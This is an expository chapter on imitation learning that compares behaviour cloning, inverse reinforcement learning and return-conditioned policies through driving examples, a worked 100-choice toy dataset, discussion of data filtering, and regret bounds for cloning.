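# Learning to act from recorded behaviour: behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and return-conditioned policies

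## Policies, trajectories and the three ways to imitate

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that builds a program's behaviour from records of how someone else behaved, such as a driver, a surgeon controlling a robot, a Go player, a writer or another program. People use it when a task is easier to show than to spell out. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that human experts can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. In an early example from the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN project used a neural network with one small hidden layer to turn a coarse image of the road, 30 by 32 units, into a steering direction. Robot arms, game-playing programs and chatbots now learn in much the same way.

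Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find behaviour that earns a high numerical score. Imitation learning usually has no such score, so it relies on recorded actions instead.

The expert is whoever produced the recorded actions, whatever their skill, and the imitator is the model that learns from them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "expert" only for proficient agents, while *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses it for anyone, good or bad. The wider sense is safer because real records come from drivers of all skill levels.

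### A drive as a chain of decisions

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) recorded the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator and trained a small network to drive in its place. Twenty times a second, the network receives a camera picture, a laser scan of the surroundings, measurements of the car's motion and a line of points along the lane ahead. It returns three numbers, for throttle, brake and steering.

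Those three numbers are an action, and the situation in which the network produces them is a state. Strictly speaking, a state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A single photograph is not a full state because it doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving. Kieto's network receives the last five frames, covering a quarter of a second, which provide some of the missing information. In practice, an imitator nearly always works from less than the full state, and sometimes from less information than the expert had.

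A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. For example, a policy might turn right at a certain junction with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, or it might always turn right. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its horizon, $H$, is the number of actions in it. At twenty decisions a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200. Kieto's training set came from 448 recordings, most of them thirty seconds long, so a typical horizon was about 600.

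How likely a given trajectory is depends partly on the driver and partly on the road. For a trajectory $\tau$ with states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$,

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h).$$

Each step has a factor $\pi$ from the policy and a factor $P$ from the world. $P$ is the transition probability, the probability of the next state given the present state and action. When the car brakes on ice, $\pi$ gives the probability of pressing the pedal and $P$ gives the probability of the skid that follows.

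Neither factor accounts for which drives end up in the folder. Kieto's recording program checked which manoeuvre the autopilot had actually performed in each run, and kept the run only if it still needed examples of that manoeuvre. This selection is part of the data-generating process, which is everything that determined what is in the records: who acted, what they saw, what they aimed at, how the world responded, and which records somebody kept.

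A reward is a number attached to each step, used to judge how good a drive was. Suppose the aim is to cross a city quickly, and each minute on the road has a reward of −1. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, or over what remains of it. A 25-minute trip has a return of −25, and ten minutes before arrival the remaining return is −10. Many textbooks, including *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite if the trajectory never ends but isn't needed for trips that do end.

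The value of a state is the average return from there onwards when a particular policy does the driving. Take the junction again, and suppose that the drivers in the records turned right 80% of the time and left 20%. Theirs is the behaviour policy, the policy (or mixture of policies) that actually produced the records. After a right turn these drivers needed ten more minutes on average; after a left turn, fifteen. Then

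- value of the junction: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−15) = −11
- advantage of turning right: −10 − (−11) = +1
- advantage of turning left: −15 − (−11) = −4

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the behaviour policy's average in the same state. It therefore depends on what these drivers tended to do as well as on the roads. If they had always turned right, the value of the junction would be −10 and the advantage of turning right would be zero, even with the same roads.

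### Sequence models as policies

A sequence model takes the items of a sequence so far and gives a probability to every candidate for the next one. In a language model the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), but they can also be the states and actions of a drive, in the order they occurred. When the next item is an action, the model gives a probability for each possible action given the history, which makes it a policy. To drive with it, we feed in the current state, draw an action from the probabilities or take the most likely one, carry it out, add the action and the new state to the history, and repeat.

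Steering is continuous, so it must be divided into discrete actions before a model can choose from them as it would from a vocabulary. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind from the self-driving company Waymo. The model receives five seconds of a traffic scene, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the motion of everyone nearby, and continues it for eleven seconds. Each action is a token that stands for a small displacement, so the model chooses where the car goes next as a language model chooses the next word, and it is trained the same way. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

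*DrivingGPT* (2024) puts camera images and driving actions into a single stream of tokens. One model then learns both factors in the product above by predicting the driver's next action and the next image. If the model is used only to drive, it needs to predict only the actions, because the real camera supplies the next image.

The fit is even closer for a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of some 32,000 to 128,000, and the transition as appending that token to the text. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model has produced "The capital is", the next action might be the token "Paris", and the next state would then be the prompt followed by "The capital is Paris". The transition is deterministic because the state and action fully determine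 the next state. The model's next-token probabilities are already a policy, so nobody has to construct one.

A special end-of-sequence token closes the trajectory, so the horizon is the number of tokens in the response. The reward, if there is one, may come all at once. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score of the whole answer. While the model writes alone, every transition has probability one, so the factors $P$ drop out of the product and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Once a user replies or a search engine returns a page, the trajectory includes text the model did not choose, and the transition is uncertain again.

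### Log loss

Training requires a measure of how badly a model predicted the expert's action. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the expert took. If the expert turned right, for example, the loss is small when the model gave turning right a high probability and large when it gave it a low one.

- The model gave "right" a probability of 0.8: log loss = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22
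- The model gave "right" a probability of 0.2: log loss = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

The log loss is zero when the model gave probability 1 to what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss over a trajectory is minus the logarithm of the policy's whole contribution to $p(\tau)$.

Log loss favours predictions that match the expert's actual frequencies over those that put nearly all the probability on the most common action. Against drivers who turn right four times in five, a model that gives "right" a probability of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50 per decision. A model that gives it 0.99 averages 0.93, because each left turn adds a loss of 4.61. For steering angles and other numerical actions, people often use the squared distance between prediction and record, as Kieto did. This is equivalent, up to constants,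 to log loss for a model whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

### The three methods

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's next action from the state. It needs only the recorded states and actions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a language model on example responses, is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions.

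Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and a policy can then optimise that reward. It generally needs to run the environment or a model of it, because the usual algorithms judge a candidate reward by working out what behaviour it would lead to and comparing that with the records. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing a city. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while an inferred reward might favour roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, which also guides the driver at intersections the expert never visited.

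Goal- and return-conditioned policies learn to predict the action from the state and an outcome of the trajectory, such as the place it reached or the return it collected. At run time the user specifies the outcome they want. Training therefore requires each trajectory to be labelled with its outcome. A goal label often takes no extra work, since a drive that ended at the station is already an example of driving to the station, but a return label requires rewards that were recorded or can be computed afterwards.

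Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe ordinary imitation as learning how the expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as learning why the expert behaves that way. Conditioning has the simpler aim of learning what the expert did when the outcome was the one requested. Each approach also makes an assumption about how the records were produced.

### Predicting the expert and replacing the expert

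There are two ways to test an imitator. An open-loop test runs the model on each state in a set of recorded drives and compares its action with the expert's. The model's actions don't affect the next state, which always comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its actions help determine the next state. Log loss on held-out records is an open-loop test.

The junction example shows that a model can predict the drivers' choices better and still have a longer average journey. The model that gave "right" a probability of 0.99 had nearly twice the log loss of the model that matched the drivers' frequencies. But if both models drive, and everything after the turn stays the same, the first takes 10.05 minutes on average and the second takes 11. Log loss does not include reward, so it does not reflect that the left turn was a poor choice.

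Errors of equal size can also have very different effects. A car whose steering is off by one degree to the left and right in turn wobbles along its lane, while a car whose steering is always off by one degree to the left leaves the road, even though the average size of their errors is the same. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used this kind of reasoning to design better open-loop measures in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They had trained a varied set of driving models in CARLA and found that prediction error and driving quality were only weakly correlated. Some models with very low error drove catastrophically, and some with fairly high error drove well. Kieto calls low error on held-out records necessary but not sufficient for driving ability, though on this evidence even "necessary" is a little strong.

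More recent results agree, though some are harder to interpret. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, compared several driving models on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and on AlpaSim, which redraws real street scenes as the car moves through them. The planner DrivoR had the best score on one of NAVSIM's two measures, 93.7 against 88.5 for their own model, but scored only 0.349 on AlpaSim, against 0.907 for theirs. Part of that gap arises because their model had trained in AlpaSim and DrivoR had not. A comparison among variants of their own model avoids this problem. Longer training on human recordings produced the smallest open-loop error in its group but also added the most at-fault failures, although the change in the overall score was within the noise. In the real-vehicle tests of *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral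 Control* (2026), too, the policy that copied the expert's steering most closely was not the one that kept closest to the path.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who found that closed-loop driving in simulation improved along with the prediction loss as they increased the computing power behind their models. They were scaling up one design on an enormous set of records, whereas Codevilla and colleagues were comparing models that differed in architecture, training data and much else. A falling loss is probably a fair guide to driving performance when scaling up a single design on that much data, but a poor one when comparing such different models.

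## Reading one set of records in three ways

The three methods are easiest to compare on a set of records small enough to work through by hand. Suppose someone faced the same one-step choice 100 times.

| Action | Times taken | Payoffs | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 1 every time | 1.00 |
| Risky | 40 | 3 ten times, 0 thirty times | 0.75 |

The arithmetic below treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, but forty attempts are too few to estimate them precisely. The standard error of the 0.75 is about 0.2, so the risky action could well be as good as the safe one.

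Behaviour cloning does not use the payoffs. The policy with the lowest log loss picks safe with probability 0.6 and risky with probability 0.4. On average it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90, the same as the expert.

Inverse reinforcement learning ignores the payoffs too, and works back from the choices to the values that might lie behind them. That takes a model of how values turn into choices. The usual one is a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, include a coefficient $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option:

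$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{risky})} = e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{risky}})}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta\,(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{risky}}) = \ln\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.405.$$

If we set $\beta$ to 1, we estimate that the safe action is worth 0.405 more than the risky one. The real difference in mean payoff is 0.25, which fits the same choices if $\beta$ is 1.62. The choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. The ranking of the two actions is the same either way, but the size of the difference can affect later decisions. If the safe action came with a fee of 0.30, someone who trusted the 0.405 estimate would pay it and lose 0.05 on average.

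A greedy policy always takes the action with the higher inferred reward, so it plays safe and earns 1.00. A policy that samples from the fitted model reproduces the 60/40 split and earns 0.90, the same as cloning.

Conditioning does use the payoffs. Ten records have a return of 3, and all ten are risky, so a policy conditioned on a return of 3 always takes the risky action and earns 0.75 on average. Seventy records have a return of at least 1, and sixty of those are safe, so a policy conditioned on a return of at least 1 takes the safe action six times in seven and earns 0.964 on average. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give the general rule. The conditioned policy's probability of an action is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, multiplied by the chance of the target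 return after that action and divided by the overall chance of that return. For the risky action and a return of at least 1, that is 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.7, or one in seven.

A modest request therefore improves on the expert's 0.90, but an ambitious one does worse. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, found the same pattern in a larger example with 100 actions. Raising the threshold for "success" first increased the improvement, then turned it negative, because the highest thresholds favoured volatile actions over good ones.

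Anyone who has the payoffs could also average them for each action and choose the action with the higher average, which is reinforcement learning in its simplest form. Here that gives 1.00 without any theory of the expert. The equivalent calculation is much harder over long horizons, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as sensitive to its settings and difficult to replicate. These difficulties are a large part of the appeal of return conditioning.

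The answers differ because each rests on a different assumption about the expert. Cloning assumes only that the expert's mixture of actions is worth reproducing, whether or not the expert wanted anything. The greedy answer assumes that the expert wanted one thing throughout, knew roughly what each action was worth, and took the risky action by mistake. If the expert enjoyed an occasional gamble, those forty choices were part of the aim, and a policy that always plays safe ignores that part. The inferred reward gap also depends on the assumed error rate. A perfectly rational expert would divide their choices only between equally good actions, so under that assumption the same records imply a gap of zero. Conditioning assumes nothing about the expert's aims, but it requires an expert who tried both actions. It also credits each payoff to the action that came before it, which is mostly a mistake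 for the ten 3s.

### Describing behaviour and explaining it

Sampling from the inferred reward gave the same policy as cloning because, with two actions and one step, every split between the actions has a reward gap that reproduces it. So nobody can tell from the 100 choices alone whether the expert was pursuing a payoff unreliably or following a habit of playing safe three times in five.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) borrow the terms "descriptive" and "normative" from economics. A descriptive model captures behaviour as it is, and their example is a cloned policy. A normative model specifies the best behaviour for some utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a normative model to give a goal-based explanation of behaviour, treating it as a more or less successful attempt to reach an aim.

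*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare the two kinds of explanation. It describes a system either as a "device", by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by what it optimises, and calculates which description fits the behaviour better. The paper's informal examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain its path better. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

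That network was first trained to copy human moves, so a goal-based description can suit a system even when its training began with cloning. Osa and colleagues similarly suggest choosing between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning according to which gives the more compact description. A direct mapping from situations to actions is often enough, but when behaviour involves planning far ahead, the goal may be much shorter to state than the actions.

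The 100 records are only weak evidence that the expert has an aim. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. By the same formula, the expert here scores 0.02. Over 100 choices, that adds up to a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 in favour of a goal over coin-flipping, and the evidence is weaker still because we chose $\beta$ to fit. The measure also gives the same score to a system that pursues a goal and one that avoids it, and a habit of playing safe 60% of the time would score 0.02 as well.

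*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by their behaviour even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. But someone choosing a method only needs to know whether the explanation still works when the situation changes, which they can test. Suppose the safe payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the expert knows it. The clone doesn't use payoffs, so it still predicts 60% safe. An expert who pursues the payoff with a $\beta$ of 1.62 would now face a gap of 1.25 and play safe about 88% of the time. A few dozen choices in the new situation would be enough to distinguish these predictions, but no number of extra records from the old situation would be.

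### The same records with a different history

If someone had hired the expert to try the risky action forty times, whatever its reward, the records would be the same, but the 0.405 would reflect the terms of the contract rather than the expert's preference. The greedy policy would still choose the safe action, and would be right only by luck. If the contract had asked for sixty tests, the inferred gap would have been −0.405 and the greedy policy would have taken the risky action every time.

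Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, describe a common algorithm with the same problem. It tries actions at random for a fixed period, then settles on whichever looked best. Its choices during the trial period contain no information about the rewards, because it would choose at random whatever the rewards were. No method can therefore estimate the sizes of the rewards from its actions alone.

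Cloning fails in a different way. The 60/40 policy is still an accurate copy of what the tester did, but hardly anyone wants to deploy a testing schedule. The conditioned policies are affected least, because the payoffs are real. The schedule still influences them somewhat. With sixty tests, a request for at least 1 would lead to the safe action 73% of the time instead of 86%. The payoff averages are more reliable than before, because the expert wasn't choosing when to gamble.

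Suppose instead that the expert chose freely, but somebody later deleted the thirty records that had zero return. This change does more damage. It leaves seventy records, sixty of the safe choice and ten of the risky one.

- Cloning now plays safe 6/7 of the time and earns 0.964. The policy has improved, but as a description of the expert it is wrong.
- The inferred reward gap grows from 0.405 to ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The greedy choice is still safe, but the expert now looks much more decided than they were.
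- Conditioning on 3, or on at least 1, gives the same policies as before. The deletion has simply done the second of these selections in advance.
- Averaging the payoffs gives 3 for the risky action against 1 for the safe one, so the method that worked best on the full records now picks the risky action every time and earns 0.75.

In the full records, the risky action produced 3 only once in four attempts, which was a reason to be cautious about asking for 3. In the edited records, it never fails. Holding back some of the records as a test set wouldn't help, because the same person deleted the failures from those too. Only information from outside would expose the problem, such as missing serial numbers or a few fresh attempts at the risky action.

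*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that conditioning on a high return creates the same distortion even when nobody has deleted any records. Every gamble succeeds in the trajectories that match the requested return, and no policy could produce such a set in the real environment. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles. A model asked for a return of 1 still gambles a third of the time, because one of the gambles sometimes gives 1 as well, and the model's average return is −0.17.

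### Questions to ask of any records

Both changes altered how the data were generated, and neither can be detected from the remaining entries. Whoever collected the records has to supply that information, starting with whether one actor produced them or many. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert, but the 100 choices could equally have come from sixty people who always play safe and forty who always gamble. The 60/40 clone would then resemble none of them, and the reward gap of 0.405 would imply a hesitancy that none of them has. In longer trajectories, the early actions often reveal who is acting, and Russo notes that when several policies produced the records, the state may need to include the history.

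We next need to know what the actor saw and which options they had. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, so the robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is there. Options matter most when inferring a reward. If the safe action was unavailable on forty of the 100 occasions, the expert chose it whenever possible, and the records are no longer evidence of a taste for risk. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes a robot that misjudges which motions a person was able to show it. The robot infers that the person wanted a spill, however reliable it assumes the person to be.

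Inferring rewards from the records requires assumptions about whether the actor was pursuing something and how reliably. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations that overestimating a person's reliability damages reward inference more than underestimating it. The 100 records help explain why. With $\beta$ set to 10, an expert facing the real payoff gap of 0.25 would be expected to gamble only about eight times in 100. The forty gambles in the records would therefore make the true payoffs look almost impossible, and the inferred gap would shrink to 0.04.

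The kind of error matters as well as the amount. A short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away, and an observer who models them as Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

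Reward inference normally assumes that the person already knows what the actions are worth, as *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) points out, so records from someone who is still learning need separate treatment. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that without further information a learner's choices can reveal only what the learner currently believes about the rewards. Those beliefs also become harder to recover as the learner settles on one action, because many different beliefs lead to nearly the same behaviour. Sorting the records by date is a quick way to check for learning. If thirty of the forty gambles fall in the first fifty choices, the expert was probably changing their mind, and the overall 60/40 split does not describe how they chose at the beginning or at the end.

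Whether outcomes followed from actions or from luck is a question about the world more than the actor. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits a return into the average return, the effect of the actor's choices and the effect of chance. The average here is 0.90, and the advantage of the risky action is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15. A payoff of 3 therefore breaks down as

$$3 = 0.90 - 0.15 + 2.25,$$

with −0.15 for skill and +2.25 for luck. A request for 3 selects the records in which the expert chose worse than average and got away with it.

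Records are also commonly filtered, often on purpose. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for household robots in simulation, keeps only "straightforward success" trajectories for picking up objects, with no drops and few collisions. This filter was chosen after cloned policies proved sensitive to the way demonstrations were done, but it leaves the records with no example of what to do after a drop. Keeping failures can destabilise training, according to *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026), because failed and successful attempts have different distributions of actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some demonstrations can harm a cloned policy even when every one of them completed the task.

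Leaving data in by default can affect a policy as much as removing it. In the robot-arm experiments of *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), many recordings began with the arm idle. When policies of one type were trained on the untrimmed recordings, the arm never left its resting position in 96% of attempts. Comparable policies succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts before the idle openings were cut and in 34 of 70 afterwards. Error on held-out demonstrations did not reveal the problem, because the human demonstrators had always moved the arm eventually.

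The last two questions are whether anyone can still ask the expert and whether anyone can still run the environment. Asking the expert "why did you gamble?" would have revealed the testing contract at once. Running the environment for another 360 tries of the risky action would have cut the standard error of its mean payoff from 0.2 to under 0.07. *Imitation Learning* (Cevher, 2025) describes interactive imitation, which requires both because the expert supplies the right action in states the imitator has reached by itself.

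The table sets the possible answers against the three methods.

| Question about the records | Behaviour cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning | Return conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor or many? | Copies the mixture, which may resemble nobody | Usually fits one reward to everyone | Can benefit from variety, if each action appears with a range of returns |
| What did the actor see, and which options were open? | The imitator needs the same relevant information | As for cloning, plus the actor's real options | The imitator needs the same relevant information |
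| Was the actor pursuing something, and how reliably? | No aim required, but the copy inherits the mistakes | Requires an aim and a fair model of the mistakes | No aim required, but the actor must have tried the better actions |
| Did outcomes follow from actions or luck? | Makes no use of outcomes | Makes no direct use of outcomes, but usually assumes that the actor knew the odds | Outcomes must follow mostly from actions |
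| Did anyone filter the records? | Copies whatever survived | Mistakes the filter for a preference | Loses the evidence of how often an action fails |
| Can anyone ask the expert again? | Helpful for states missing from the records | Helpful for checking the inferred aim | Helpful for returns missing from the records |
| Can anyone run the environment? | Necessary only for a closed-loop test | Usually necessary for training as well | Necessary only for checking whether the requested return arrives |

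## Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest of the three methods and usually the one to try first.

### The procedure

1. Divide the records into a training set and a held-out set, keeping each trajectory whole. Neighbouring frames of a drive are almost identical, so a split by frames would put near-copies of the training data into the held-out set.
2. Decide what the imitator receives as input and how it represents its actions.
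3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total log loss over the recorded steps.
4. Stop when the log loss on the held-out trajectories stops falling, and keep a few earlier versions of the model.
5. Run the policy, and compare its return or success rate with the expert's.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss usually excludes the prompt tokens, because the user wrote them and only the response contains the expert's actions.

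Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a version of the road-following network ALVINN that was trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau already saw a difficulty with recording a human driver instead. Good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so their records contain no examples of getting back there.

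The later version in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* learned from a human driver in about five minutes. As the person drove a van at 4 miles per hour, the program paired each camera image with the driver's steering direction. It also made 14 copies of each image, shifted sideways in steps of 25 centimetres so that the van seemed to be off-centre, and corrected the steering direction for each copy. To prevent a long straight stretch from teaching the network to go straight everywhere, the program kept a varied pool of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, the ten that the network predicted best and five chosen at random. Afterwards the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had never seen.

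The shifted images added information that the records lacked. Generating them required knowledge of how a road looks from half a metre to the left and how a driver should respond. Without such knowledge, cloning can learn only from the states the expert visited.

ALVINN's output was a row of units, one for each steering direction, and it was trained to produce a "hill" of activity around the correct one. At a fork, the early network could produce two hills, and the steering often swung between them. A model that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error does worse, because its best prediction is the average of left and right, which steers between the roads. A model that assigns a probability to each direction can represent both choices and then select one.

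### What cloning assumes

The main assumption, called realisability, is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert's policy or comes very close. The model must also receive the information the expert's choices depended on. If drivers brake when they hear a siren, a network without audio input can learn only how often drivers brake without a visible cause.

Cloning is usually measured by regret, the expert's average return minus the imitator's, so an imitator can have low regret even if the expert is poor. In the example of the 100 choices, the clone had zero regret, although always playing safe would have earned more. Regret can also be negative, since an imitator that departs from a poor expert sometimes does better.

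### How errors accumulate

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the imitator chooses a different action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and returns lie between 0 and a maximum $R$. A held-out test estimates $\varepsilon$.

Start the expert and the imitator in the same state and give them the same luck, so that the same lights turn red and the same pedestrians step out. Their trajectories are identical until the imitator first chooses a different action. Up to that point the imitator is in states that the expert visits, so the chance of at least one difference in $H$ steps is no more than $H\varepsilon$. If there is no difference, the returns are equal. If there is one, the imitator loses at most everything, which is $R$. Therefore

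$$\text{regret} \le R \cdot H\varepsilon.$$

With a reward of up to 1 at every step (dense rewards), $R = H$ and the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) made this quadratic growth famous. A longer task has more steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and more reward left to lose after one. With a single reward of 1 for finishing the task, $R = 1$ and the bound is only $H\varepsilon$.

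Suppose an imitator makes an error on 1% of steps in a task that lasts 100 steps and gives one point for each correct step. How many points it loses depends on what happens after an error.

| After an error | Average number of steps lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The imitator recovers at the next step | 1.0 |
| Every step is wrong until a further error cancels the first | 28.7 |
| Every later step is wrong | 37.2 |
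| The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |

The 28.7 comes from a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for sequences in which each prediction builds on the last one. The bound is useless here because the loss cannot exceed 100 steps out of 100 anyway. The quadratic growth in loss is easier to see when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.01% with no recovery, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises the average loss from 0.5 to 2.0 steps.

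Held-out error is the same in the first three rows of the table because it is measured only on states that the expert visited. Once the imitator leaves those states, its behaviour depends on how the model happens to generalise. The imitator is trained on the expert's distribution of states, but its performance depends on its own distribution. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this mismatch by its standard name, covariate shift.

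### Counting errors by the trajectory

The quadratic bound was the standard argument against cloning for over a decade. It takes $\varepsilon$ as given but does not show how $\varepsilon$ depends on the records. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra asked how much regret remains after training on $n$ trajectories, and compared whole trajectories instead of single steps.

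The idea is easiest to follow with a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Training picks a candidate that agrees with every recorded action, since a single disagreement would make the log loss infinite. Now consider a bad candidate, one that departs from the expert somewhere in a share $p$ of all trajectories. It agrees with all $n$ recorded trajectories by luck with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. If we are willing to be wrong with probability $\delta$, we can conclude that

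$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \text{regret} \le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon now matters only through $R$ and the size of the policy class. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded trajectories and 95% confidence, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of trajectories, whether they are 100 or 10,000 steps long.

This is compatible with the older bound. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step trajectories. Its chance of matching ten recorded trajectories without error is about one in 23,000, so training would almost certainly have eliminated it. Longer trajectories make a policy with a given error rate more likely to deviate from the recorded data, and so more likely to be eliminated. For a fixed number of trajectories, the per-step error that remains after training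 therefore shrinks as trajectories get longer.

Log loss extends the argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions. Because the world's contribution to $p(\tau)$ is the same for every policy, minimising log loss means choosing the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most probable. Cao and Xie (2026) explain in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this choice keeps the expert's and the imitator's distributions of trajectories close in squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and that a small distance limits the regret.

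For deterministic experts, the rates depend on whether the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. If it doesn't, it learns a separate policy for each step from a class $\Pi_1$, and $\ln|\Pi|$ becomes $H\ln|\Pi_1|$. The table leaves out constants and the confidence term.

| | One reward of at most 1 ($R = 1$) | Reward at every step ($R = H$) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
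| Separate policy for each step | $H\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ |

The rate in the bottom right corner is still quadratic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that no method can avoid this in the tabular setting, where the policy is a lookup table with nothing shared between its entries. The top row describes neural networks better, because they nearly always share parameters. For example, a driving network applies the same weights to every frame, and a language model applies the same weights to every token.

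Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policy class, letting the imitator ask the expert what to do during training cannot improve on these rates in the worst case.

Stochastic experts are harder to copy. The general rate is $R\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, so four times as many records halve the regret instead of quartering it. In the example with 100 choices, if the expert's true frequency of playing safe is 0.6, the recorded frequency has a standard error of about 0.05. A deviation of that size changes the clone's average payoff by about 0.012, up or down, because the two actions' payoffs differ by 0.25. Cao and Xie note that the slower rate is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. If an expert mixes only between equally good actions, getting the proportions slightly wrong does not change the average payoff.

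Foster and colleagues found that regret did not grow noticeably as they lengthened the horizon in experiments on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They also trained a transformer to complete strings of correctly nested brackets, as a small model of language generation. The effect of the horizon is harder to isolate in this task, because longer strings can nest more deeply and need a more complex policy, and under the theory, regret can grow with policy complexity.

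These results are good reason not to treat quadratic growth as a law of behaviour cloning, but they are no guide to how many demonstrations to collect. A network with ten million 16-bit parameters has a $\ln|\Pi|$ of about 110 million, so it would need more than 100 million trajectories according to the simple formula. Real networks need far fewer, for reasons that counting candidate policies doesn't capture.

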